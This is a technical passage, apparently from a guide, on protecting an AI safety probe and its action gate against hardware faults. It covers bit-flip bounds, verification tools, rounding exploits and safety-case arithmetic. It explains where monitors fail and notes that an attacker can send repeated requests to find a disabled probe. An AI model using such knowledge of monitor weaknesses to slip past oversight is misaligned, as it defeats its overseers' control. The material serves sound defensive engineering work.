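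The program can make the probe safer by replacing each out-of-range activation with whichever end of its range gives the higher score. A fault that produces an out-of-range value can then raise the score but never lower it, so most flips in a top exponent bit could not suppress an alarm. However, this also raises the score slightly whenever a fault-free activation falls outside its range.

### Wrong weights

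If a fault changes weight wᵢ to wᵢ′, and the matching activation never exceeds Aᵢ in size, then

change in score ≤ |wᵢ′ − wᵢ| × Aᵢ

In bfloat16, a single bit flip can turn a weight of 0.02 into more than 10³⁶, so this bound is useless unless the program also clips the weights. With weights clipped to ±0.02 and activations to ±8, a wrong weight changes the score by at most 0.04 × 8 = 0.32, the same as a wrong activation.

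Storing the weights as 8-bit whole numbers limits how much one bit flip can change the score, without clipping the weights. The program multiplies each whole number by a common step size to recover the weight. Flipping the top bit causes the largest change, 128 steps, which would turn 85 into −43, for example. If 127 steps equal 0.02, one flip changes a weight by at most about 0.0202 and the score by at most 0.16. The step size needs separate protection, because an error in it rescales all 4,096 weights.

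Alternatively, the program can clip each product to ±0.16. An error in the weight, the activation or the multiplication can then change each product by at most 0.32. This requires only one limit, which is easier to protect than 4,096 pairs.

### What the bound leaves out

Some faults fall outside these bounds and need protection from earlier sections:

| Fault | Why the bound doesn't help | Protection |
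|---|---|---|
| Error in an earlier layer of the watched model | It can change all 4,096 activations, and the bound rises to about 1,311 | Checksums on the model's matrix products, or a second run of the model |
| Error in the running sum | The sum can take any value after the last clipped product | A second run of the probe |
| Error in the clipping code or its limits | A corrupted value can enter the sum unclipped | Control-flow signatures, and a checksum over the limits |
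| Error in the threshold | The correct score is compared with the wrong number | Three stored copies |
| Error in the verdict | It happens after the comparison | Coded permissions checked by the gate |

The bound is also loose for a GPU defect that zeroes every sixteenth product. Such a defect makes 256 products wrong and would typically move the score by about 0.4, but the bound allows a change of up to 82. It is this large because it covers the worst case, in which every error pushes the score in the same direction by the largest possible amount.

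### A second check for scores near the threshold

With a threshold of 5 and up to three wrong activations, a computed score below 4.04 is safe to permit and one above 5.96 is a genuine alarm. The gate can hold anything in between until a second check finishes.

Since the activations may be wrong, a second machine has to rerun the watched model up to the layer the probe reads. It also has to process the earlier tokens, since a token's activations depend on them. If one token in 10,000 falls in the doubtful range and the second machine must process 250 tokens each time, the second check adds at most 2.5 percent to the watched model's work. The gate should block if either machine's score exceeds the threshold, so that hardware faults can't cause a missed alarm as long as one of the machines works correctly.

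An operator without a second machine can lower the threshold from 5 to 4.04. Up to three wrong activations then can't suppress an alarm that the probe would have raised at the original threshold on fault-free hardware, but harmless text that scores between 4.04 and 5 triggers false alarms.

### Proving that a bit flip does no harm

A line of algebra is enough to bound the effect of a wrong weight on a single weighted sum. Bounding the effect is much harder in a monitor with several layers, because the error passes through all the later ones. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this called BFAVerifier. It works on quantised networks, which store their weights and constants (together, their parameters) as small whole numbers. The paper is about attackers who flip bits, but the proofs also cover accidental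 flips.

The tool takes a network, a set of similar inputs that the network classifies correctly, and a limit on the number of flipped bits. It then tries to prove that flipping up to that many bits in any one parameter does not change how the network classifies any of these inputs.

BFAVerifier treats a parameter as a symbol that could have any value in a range, rather than separately testing each of the 162 possible combinations of one to four flips in an 8-bit parameter. For example, the 4-bit parameter −1 is stored as 1111, and one flip can turn it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. The tool can cover the three negative results with one range and treat 7 separately. It then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have. If the correct class still has the highest score in every case, the parameter is safe. If not, the tool splits the range in half and tries again.

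Some parameters remain unresolved because the calculated limits are wider than the range of values the neurons can actually take. For these, BFAVerifier translates the network and the possible flips into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A standard solver then either proves that no harmful flip exists or finds one. This second stage gives exact answers but can take a very long time.

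Zhang and colleagues tested whole networks that recognise handwritten digits or advise drones on avoiding collisions. Each check below covers all the network's parameters, but only one set of inputs or one safety rule. The first row covers a single flip, and the others allow up to one, two and four flips.

| Network | Parameters | Checks | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | No answer within an hour |
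|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small digit networks, 8-bit | 8,280–52,460 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance, 8-bit | About 13,000 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Digits, three hidden layers of 100 neurons | 109,700 | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digits, five hidden layers of 100 neurons | 129,900 | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

In the collision-avoidance networks, the first stage proved on average at least 98 percent of the parameters safe, but most checks found a harmful flip. A network fails the check if even one of its thousands of parameters is vulnerable, so it can fail even when nearly all of them are safe. The tool can list the parameters it couldn't prove safe, and a designer of a large monitor could protect those first.

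The first stage took about six minutes per check on the collision-avoidance networks and 12 to 34 minutes on the two largest digit networks. In a separate test on samples of parameters, the first stage took about 15 GPU-hours for the 8-bit networks, while testing each flip separately took 488. That test included networks with up to six million parameters, but no whole network larger than 129,900 parameters went through the full check.

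A monitor with eight billion weights is therefore far too large for such a proof, but a small probe with a hidden layer may not be. A probe with 4,096 inputs and 24 hidden neurons has about 98,000 parameters, which is within the range the paper covers, though nobody seems to have tried this. The developer could check each recorded dangerous input and prove that no flip in a single parameter suppresses its alarm, but the proof would not extend to other dangerous inputs.

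BFAVerifier also doesn't cover wrong activations, wrong arithmetic or errors in two parameters at once. The network with 129,900 parameters has about 8.4 billion pairs of parameters. Zhang and colleagues advise testing rather than proof for networks with floating-point weights, because bit flips in the exponent can almost always break such networks.

### Neurons that fail at random

Worst-case proofs become very pessimistic when many parts can fail. One alternative is to assume that faults occur at random and calculate how likely they are to do harm. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) does this for neurons that fail independently and then output zero.

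Checking every combination of failed neurons is impossible for a large network, since n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations. The paper proves that even approximating the average error to a fixed accuracy is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves all such cases in a reasonable time. It avoids this problem by assuming that failures are rare and that their effects nearly add up. For each neuron, it calculates how much the output would change if that neuron alone failed, using the slope of the output. If every neuron fails with probability p, then approximately

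average error = p × (sum of the separate changes)

variance = p × (sum of their squares)

The variance measures how widely the error spreads around its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the error is more than t away from its average is at most the variance divided by t².

The probe's score is a plain sum, so changes to the products add up exactly. Suppose the products for a dangerous token add up to 6, the constant b is zero and the threshold is 5. Suppose the products are also about equal in absolute value, with absolute values that add up to 100 and squares that add up to 2.44. If each product becomes zero with probability 0.001, the score drops by 0.006 on average, with a variance of 0.00244. The alarm disappears only if the score drops by at least 1, and the chance of that is at most 0.00244/0.994², or about 0.25 percent.

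The worst-case bound is less useful here. Losing one product can lower the score by at most 0.16, so losing six can't suppress the alarm, but losing seven might. About four products fail on average, and seven or more fail about 12 percent of the time. The bound gives no guarantee in those cases, although the alarm would nearly always still go off.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also show that using several copies of a network can strengthen the guarantee. If each copy has less than a one in three chance of a large error, and the copies fail independently, the chance of a large error in the median of their outputs falls exponentially as copies are added. In one test on handwritten digits, the goal was a chance of at most one in 100,000 that faults would increase the network's error measure by 0.009 or more. The method required 20 copies of a network with 500 neurons in its first layer.

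The guarantee for networks depends on several assumptions:

- Each neuron fails with a probability of no more than about one in 1,000.
- Each layer has at least about 100 neurons.
- Neighbouring neurons compute similar things, so no single neuron matters much.
- The network's output changes smoothly. The approximation fails for networks with ReLU, a common step that sets negative values to zero.

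The third condition matters for probes too. The variance of the error is p/n if the output is the average of n equal inputs, but p if the output depends on only one of them. A probe that puts most of its weight on a few activations is therefore much more sensitive to hardware errors than one that spreads its weight over thousands.

The assumption of independent failures suits neuromorphic chips, the paper's intended hardware, because each neuron is a separate physical component. It doesn't suit a GPU, where one circuit handles many neurons, so a single defect can zero 256 of the probe's products on every token. With independent failures at a rate of one in 1,000, that many products would practically never fail on the same token.

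Shuffling might make a similar calculation valid for such a defect. If the program puts the products in a new random order for each token, a defect that zeroes every sixteenth position removes a random sixteenth of the products. For products that add up to 8, the sum drops by 0.5 on average, with a variance of about 0.14. The chance that the sum falls below a threshold of 5 is then at most 0.14/2.5², or about 2.3 percent. This extension of the argument is not in the paper, and it assumes that the shuffling works correctly.

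### Can a tolerant pattern monitor absorb hardware errors?

Cheng's robust pattern monitor provably raises no alarm if every activation at a chosen layer is within Δ of its value for some training example. The proof doesn't depend on why the activations differ, so it seems the monitor can also tolerate hardware errors that move them by less than Δ, as long as the later layers and the monitor itself work correctly. This is an inference, since Cheng considers only input changes, such as different lighting, and doesn't test hardware faults.

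The tolerance has to cover both kinds of change together. If Δ is 0.01 and daylight has already moved an activation by 0.008, an error that moves it another 0.004 in the same direction brings the total to 0.012, which exceeds the limit. Flips in the low fraction bits of small activations would often stay within a tolerance of this size, while flips in the high exponent bits usually would not.

Absorbing errors in this way can prevent only false alarms. It could even cause missed alarms, because a fault could turn an unfamiliar pattern into an accepted one. An on/off pattern also hides very large errors, because it ignores the size of each neuron's value. Cheng's extended version uses two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals its value falls in. If the top interval starts just above the highest value seen in training, the monitor could detect many of these large errors.

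### Proofs about exact numbers and chips that round

Most proofs about neural networks treat activations and weights as exact real numbers, but chips round after nearly every operation, so even hardware that works correctly can behave differently from the network in the proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x/(|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003.

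An attacker can turn such tiny differences into completely different behaviour. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added small detectors to a network that recognises handwritten digits. One detector computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic the 1 is lost in rounding and the answer is 0. They connected the detector to the rest of the network so that one of these answers made it misclassify nearly every digit. Accuracy was 98.11 percent at one precision and 0.11 percent at the other.

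Other detectors respond to the order in which the chip adds numbers. With one of them, the network was 0.11 percent accurate on a GPU when it processed one image at a time and 98.11 percent accurate when it processed ten at a time, because the GPU added the numbers in a different order.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verification tools, some in several configurations. All of them missed the precision detector and the hardest order detector, which adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. That order gives 512, but if 2²⁴ comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. None of the eight environments in the study used an order that triggered this detector, but a guarantee should cover orders that other hardware might use.

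The tools failed because they calculated limits for one order of addition, and those limits may not hold for another. Szász and colleagues prove this for a plain sum, so it also applies to the probe. A tool that follows the exact order and precision of the deployed program gives valid limits, but servers often change the order when the workload changes.

A wider bound holds for every order. In the standard analysis that Murray (2026) uses in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, the rounding error in a sum of n products is at most

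((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

plus a negligible amount for extremely small numbers. Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. The bound requires that no number overflows. For the sum with 512 ones, it allows an error of about 1,028, which covers both 512 and 0. A tool that used this bound would have refused to certify the network.

Murray examined tools that certify classifications as robust by checking that the winning class's lead is too large for any small change in the input to erase. One existing tool had formally verified code and calculated with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic had no rounding errors, but it did not account for rounding errors in the network.

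With ordinary networks, Murray could refute the tool's certificates only for input changes too small to matter. He then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit-recognition network and subtracted the effect in the next layer. These changes nearly cancel out in exact arithmetic, but on a real chip the large numbers cause large rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. The altered network was still 98.33 percent accurate, and the tool certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. He found 370 such cases for a similarly altered network that recognises objects in colour photographs.

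Murray's own tool increases the lead that the winning class needs by an upper bound on the network's rounding errors. It rejected every certificate that he had refuted and takes a few milliseconds per image. For ordinary digit recognition, the share of images it could certify fell only from 95.74 to 95.50 percent. For the colour photographs, it fell from 46.12 to 18.90 percent, or to 32.95 percent when the tool also measured the rounding errors in a 64-bit run. Murray checked the mathematics with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that implements it.

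Proving properties of the program itself avoids the gap, but is not yet practical for whole networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose verification tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools got 11 percent right and 3 percent wrong, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. They are still useful for code as simple as the probe's loop.

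The formula above gives a limit on the probe's rounding error. With weights up to 0.02 and activations clipped to ±8, the absolute values of the products add up to at most 656, even if some activations are wrong. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is then at most 0.16, whatever the order of addition. If the program kept the running sum in bfloat16, the limit would be in the billions.

The developer can add this limit to the one for hardware faults. With up to three wrong activations and a threshold of 5, the doubtful range grows from 4.04–5.96 to 3.88–6.12. Adding up the products in 64-bit arithmetic reduces the rounding error to less than a billionth, so the doubtful range returns almost exactly to its original size.

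## Judging whether the whole monitor is reliable enough

Checksums, fault-injection results and proofs each cover one part of a monitor. Before the probe goes into service, someone, preferably not the developer, has to judge whether the whole monitor is reliable enough. That assessor needs one argument that connects all the evidence and makes gaps easy to see.

Engineers in nuclear power and other safety-critical industries call such an argument a safety case. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, use a definition that limits a safety case to a given application in a given environment, so one written for a probe on one model and one type of GPU doesn't automatically cover a different model or GPU type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess a case by asking whether its logic holds, how probable its claim is, whether it survives deliberate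 objections, and which risks remain.

### The structure of the argument

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, the study of activation limits by Florian Geissler and colleagues, is a good model for a safety case about hardware faults. The top goal in its argument is that an image classifier is sufficiently safe despite bit flips. Three goals support it: the system detects critical errors, mitigates them, and doesn't make the remaining errors more severe. Each supporting goal has its own evidence, and the whole argument rests on seven stated assumptions.

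The probe's safety case can have the same parts:

| Part | Image classifier with activation limits | Probe in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Sufficiently safe despite bit flips | Hardware faults cause fewer than one missed alarm per 100 million hours |
| Fault model | Flipped bits in weights and activations | Flipped bits, defective arithmetic, skipped steps, wrong activations |
| Protections | Limits on activations | Checksums, copies of the threshold, a second run, limits on the score |
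| Measured coverage | At least 98.9% of harmful single flips | A separate figure for each type of fault |
| Response | Reset the value; rerun or fall back after NaN or infinity | Rerun, move the probe, use a simpler monitor, block |
| Remaining risk | Wrong classifications, weighted by severity | Missed alarms from faults that nothing caught in time |

The severity goal matters because a repair can itself do harm, for example by turning an absurd score into a believable wrong one. Geissler's team checked for this kind of harm with traffic-camera images. They counted an error as critical if it put an object in a less vulnerable group, such as by classifying a pedestrian as a car. With activation limits, a similar or smaller share of the remaining errors was critical.

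They combine the parts in a formula for each type of fault:

loss = fault probability × [(1 − detection) + (1 − mitigation)]

The total risk is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by its severity. If the system detects 99 percent of harmful faults and deals correctly with 98 percent of those it detects, the term in brackets is (1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.98) = 0.03. The exact share of faults that still do harm is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298, so the formula slightly overstates the risk.

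An assessor calculating missed alarms needs the detection term to be the share of harmful errors that caused an out-of-range event. Geissler and colleagues report this share, which is the 98.9 percent in the table, but they link the detection term to the reverse, the share of out-of-range events that proved harmful.

The number of injected faults can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In one of the networks, 100,000 random flips in activations caused only about 1,300 misclassifications. Only these harmful flips count towards n in the 3/n rule, so although the limits missed none of them, the true share of misses could still be 0.23 percent.

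The researchers call their safety case "prototypical", which is fair, because it also leaves a lot open. They assumed the fault rate, so the study shows how much the limits reduce the risk but can't show that the final risk is low enough. They tested only bit flips, not defective logic, and injected them into the network's weights and layer outputs but not into the stored limits or the code that checks them. They also assumed that a fallback system or a rerun is available, and that numbers have eight exponent bits. Their limits depend on the images used to set them. An assessor of the probe would have to replace each assumption with evidence.

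### A calculation for the running example

Suppose the probe misses 5 percent of dangerous tokens on correct hardware. Suppose also that a transient fault suppresses an alarm in one verdict per billion, and that one machine in 1,000 has a defect that makes its probe lose 10 percent of its alarms. All these inputs are illustrative. If dangerous tokens are spread evenly over the machines, the result is:

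| Cause | Share of alarms missed | Missed per million dangerous tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's own mistakes | 5 × 10⁻² | 50,000 |
| Transient faults | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 |
| Defective machines | 1/1,000 × 10% = 10⁻⁴ | 100 |

The total miss rate is about 5.01 percent. Perfect hardware would prevent about 100 missed alarms per million dangerous tokens, while lowering the probe's own miss rate from 5 to 4.9 percent would prevent 1,000. With these numbers, the developer should work on the probe.

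The result changes if a fault can disable a probe. Suppose that one machine in 100 gets a corrupted threshold each day, at a random time, and raises no alarms until the next check. Particle strikes would corrupt thresholds far less often than this, but a faulty release process could do it this often.

With a daily check, each affected probe is down for half a day on average. The share of missed alarms is 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻³, or 5,000 per million dangerous tokens. With a check every minute, the average outage is 30 seconds and the share falls to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 3.5 per million. Checking every minute instead of daily therefore prevents about as many missed alarms as lowering the probe's miss rate from 5 to 4.5 percent, and it takes only a few microseconds of computing per minute.

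Faults would cause as many missed alarms as the probe's own mistakes only if they kept about one probe in 20 disabled at any time. Even at much lower fault rates, protecting the hardware can be a better investment than improving the probe, if protection is cheap and the probe is hard to improve. Protection also matters more as the probe improves. At a miss rate of one in 10,000, the defective machines in the table would cause as many missed alarms as the probe's own mistakes.

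Today's probes are far from that, as the miss rates measured for Gemini's probes show. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that probes for sabotage and deception beat every text monitor given only the model's actions. It also found that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use, which limits how far an operator can reduce missed alarms by lowering the threshold.

### Why persistent and shared faults come first

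In the example, each transient fault corrupts at most one verdict, so transient faults would have to be 100,000 times as frequent to cause as many missed alarms as the defective machines.

Averages also understate the danger from disabled probes. With the daily threshold check, about 0.5 percent of probes are disabled at any moment. An attacker who sends the same request to randomly chosen machines 100 times has about a 39 percent chance of reaching at least one disabled probe. Checking every minute reduces that chance to about 0.035 percent. Repeating a request doesn't help against healthy probes, because they give it almost the same score each time. The attacker can still rephrase the request, so the quality of the probe still matters.

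A shared fault removes the protection everywhere at once. If a bad release disables every probe for one day a year, the operator loses 1/365 of the year's alarms, or 2.7 × 10⁻³, which is 27 times the loss from the defective machines.

The calculation also tests whether the requirement makes sense. If one dangerous token arrives per week, the defective machines cause 10⁻⁴/168, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷, missed alarms per hour, which is 60 times the limit of 10⁻⁸ in the running example. But the probe's mistakes cause 3 × 10⁻⁴ missed alarms per hour, which is 30,000 times the limit.

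A hardware limit of 1 percent of the probe's own misses, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, would be easier to justify. The defective machines would meet it without further protection. Corrupted thresholds would exceed it tenfold if they were checked daily, but would stay far below it if they were checked every minute. An operator who wants the stricter limit should be able to explain what it adds while the probe itself misses one danger in 20.

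### When coverage figures can't be multiplied

Suppose two checks each catch 90 percent of harmful faults. If their misses are independent, only 1 percent of the faults escape both. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second check adds nothing and 10 percent escape.

Real checks usually lie between these extremes, because some faults are harder to catch than others. Suppose 90 percent of the harmful faults are bit flips, and each check misses 1 percent of them. The other 10 percent set products to zero, and each check misses 91 percent of those. Each check then misses 10 percent overall. Even if the misses are independent within each type, the share that escapes both is

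0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 8.3 percent

This could easily happen with limits on the activations and limits on the score, since zeros can pass both. A tester can account for this by running both checks on the same injected faults and counting the faults that both miss. With only separate figures for each check, the tester can safely claim no more than the coverage of the better one.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the same problem for software, where separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Rushby found a different pair of numbers that an assessor may multiply. Their work grew out of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where a complex software system and a simple hard-wired one can each shut down the reactor.

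The simple system may be simple enough to have no design flaws. An assessor can then multiply the probability that the complex system fails when needed by the probability that the simple one has any relevant flaw. Multiplying is valid because learning that the simple system has a flaw doesn't make the complex one more likely to fail on a particular occasion. The product is a cautious upper limit on the probability that both systems fail, because it assumes that a flawed simple system always fails when the complex one does.

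For a system with a monitor, they add a term for shared mechanisms:

failure rate ≤ M + F × P

Here F is the failure rate of the watched system, P is the probability that the monitor has a relevant flaw, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the system and monitor share. This can help with the gate that blocks actions without a valid permission, because the gate's code is short enough to verify. It doesn't help with the probe's verdicts, because we know the probe is imperfect, so P is 1.

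Suppose the probe crashes once per 1,000 hours, and the assessor sees a one in 1,000 chance that the gate has a design flaw that lets actions through after a crash. The rate of unprotected crashes is then at most 10⁻⁶ per hour. If both parts read the same settings file, and an error in it disables both once per 100,000 hours, M adds 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times as much. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures for simplicity, so the assessor has to add the gate's own hardware faults separately.

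### How doubt about coverage enters the result

Measured coverage is an estimate, and a small error matters a lot when coverage is high. If the measured value is 99 percent but the true value is 98, twice as many faults escape detection as expected.

Suppose a tester injects 300 faults that would each suppress an alarm, and the checks catch 297. The estimated catch rate is 99 percent, but with three misses in 300, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of faults missed is about 2.6 percent. Using that bound, the checks would reduce the 10⁻⁴ loss from defective machines to at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, rather than the 10⁻⁶ implied by the estimate.

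The bound accounts only for chance error in the test results. Injected faults may also differ from real ones, and more tests of the same kind don't fix that. The tests of *Safe-NEureka* used 100,000 injections per scenario, so chance error was small. But they injected only one transient fault per run, and they used small network layers because gate-level simulation is slow.

Bloomfield and colleagues offer a cautious way to include such doubt. Suppose an expert believes that a failure probability is below y, but has a doubt x that this is wrong. In the worst case, the probability is y if the expert is right and 1 if not, which gives

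(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

For the probe's checks, y is 2.6 percent. The assessor might allow 5 percent for doubt about the statistical bound and 10 percent for doubt about whether the injected faults are realistic, so x is at most 15 percent. The result is about 17 percent, so the calculation should use a coverage of 83 percent instead of 99. Injecting 100 times as many faults, with the same share escaping, would lower the 17 percent only to about 16. Showing that the injected faults resemble those of real defective chips would lower it far more, because it would reduce the 10 percent.

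This worst case is pessimistic because it assumes that the checks catch nothing if the expert is wrong. If the assessor can justify assuming that the checks would still catch half of the faults, the share that escapes falls to about 10 percent. Even so, the method is useful for limiting strong claims. For example, an expert who believes that a failure probability is below one in 10,000, and wants to claim that it is below one in 1,000, needs 99.91 percent confidence in that belief.

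Experts rarely have such confidence. Bloomfield's team asked 12 of them to judge a safety function from the nuclear industry. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90 percent confident that it would fail on fewer than one demand in 100. But their average estimate of the failure probability was still about one in 100, because they allowed for a small chance that the system was much worse.

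### Questions for the developer

An assessor can start with these questions and ask for records rather than assurances.

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Who checks the checker? | Results of faults injected into the comparison code, the stored limits and the supervisor |
| What do the model and the monitor share? | A list of shared chips, memory, power, clocks, software and settings, with a test that disables each one |
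| When did someone last test the protection with injected faults? | A dated report with the software version, the chip type, the number of harmful faults and the number missed |
| How long can the monitor stay broken? | The longest measured time from an injected fault to its detection |
| Does an alarm lead to action? | A test from a dangerous prompt to a blocked action |
| What harm can a false hardware alarm do? | A test of the response at the worst possible moment |
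| What has changed since the last test? | A comparison of the tested versions with those in service |

The checker should be simpler than the part it checks. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of the guards that watch a learned component, because it could make the guards' behaviour impossible to verify. This advice can't apply to the probe, which is a learned guard, but it can apply to the supervisor and the gate. The templates also separate the claim that a guard detects danger from the claim that the recovery works, and the two claims need separate evidence.

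The list of shared parts must include files as well as hardware, because three machines that load the same wrong threshold from a file fail together. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes the principle of independent layers of protection from nuclear power, but warns that duplicating hardware helps less with AI because AI systems are software.

An incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows why the assessor should trace an alarm through to the action it is meant to trigger. As Littlewood and Rushby describe it, two engines stopped over Europe because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the "healthiest" one was in charge, but its commands never reached the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm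 unless both control computers had failed. A gate that ignores the probe whenever another monitor reports good health could fail in the same way.

False alarms can be dangerous too. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their displays temporarily went blank. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data connection and triggered an automatic reset, but the roll rates were real. Limits on activations rely on the same assumption that a very unusual value means broken hardware, when an attacker's unusual prompt could also produce one. The gate should therefore stay closed when a value is out of range.

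Testing the parts separately doesn't replace testing the whole system. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulations of the complete system revealed safety violations that offline tests had missed. Ferreira and colleagues suggest running the same scenarios with and without the monitor. The assessor can then count the dangerous actions the monitor prevented, the dangerous actions that still got through, and the harmless actions it blocked.

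### What to retest after a change

Test results apply only to the version tested. The A320 recall showed that new software can remove protection from unchanged hardware, and other changes can have a similar effect.

| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor software or compiler | Checksum coverage, the second run, the handling of NaN | Flips in every stored bit, wrong sums, NaN, skipped steps |
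| Chip or driver | Fault types, rounding, timing | Arithmetic faults, healthy differences between copies, timeouts |
| Number format | The size of errors, limits on values | Flips at every bit position, accuracy on healthy hardware |
| Watched model | The probe's miss rate, activation ranges, stored test answers | Training, calibration, the whole chain of tests |

Changing the number format can make a check miss errors it used to catch, even if its code stays the same. In bfloat16, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.02 produces a number above 10³⁶, which pushes the score outside its limits of ±100 for almost any activation. In a common 8-bit format with four exponent bits, the same flip produces about 5. If the matching activation is −1, a dangerous token that should score 8 now scores about 3. With a threshold of 5, the probe doesn't flag the token, and the limit check doesn't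 detect the error because the score is within ±100. A checksum over the weights would still catch this flip, but the same error in a copy of the weight inside the processor could go undetected.

Geissler and colleagues found that faults produced infinities and NaNs slightly differently on CPUs and GPUs, and with different batch sizes. A test on a developer's workstation is therefore weak evidence of how errors will appear on a busy server.

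The probe's miss rate can change even if the operator changes nothing, because users start writing longer prompts or attackers find new wordings. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on very long ones. The operator should therefore regularly remeasure the miss rate on newly collected dangerous examples. The bit-flip tests on the probe take seconds and can run before every release, while tests that simulate defective arithmetic can wait until a change affects the arithmetic.
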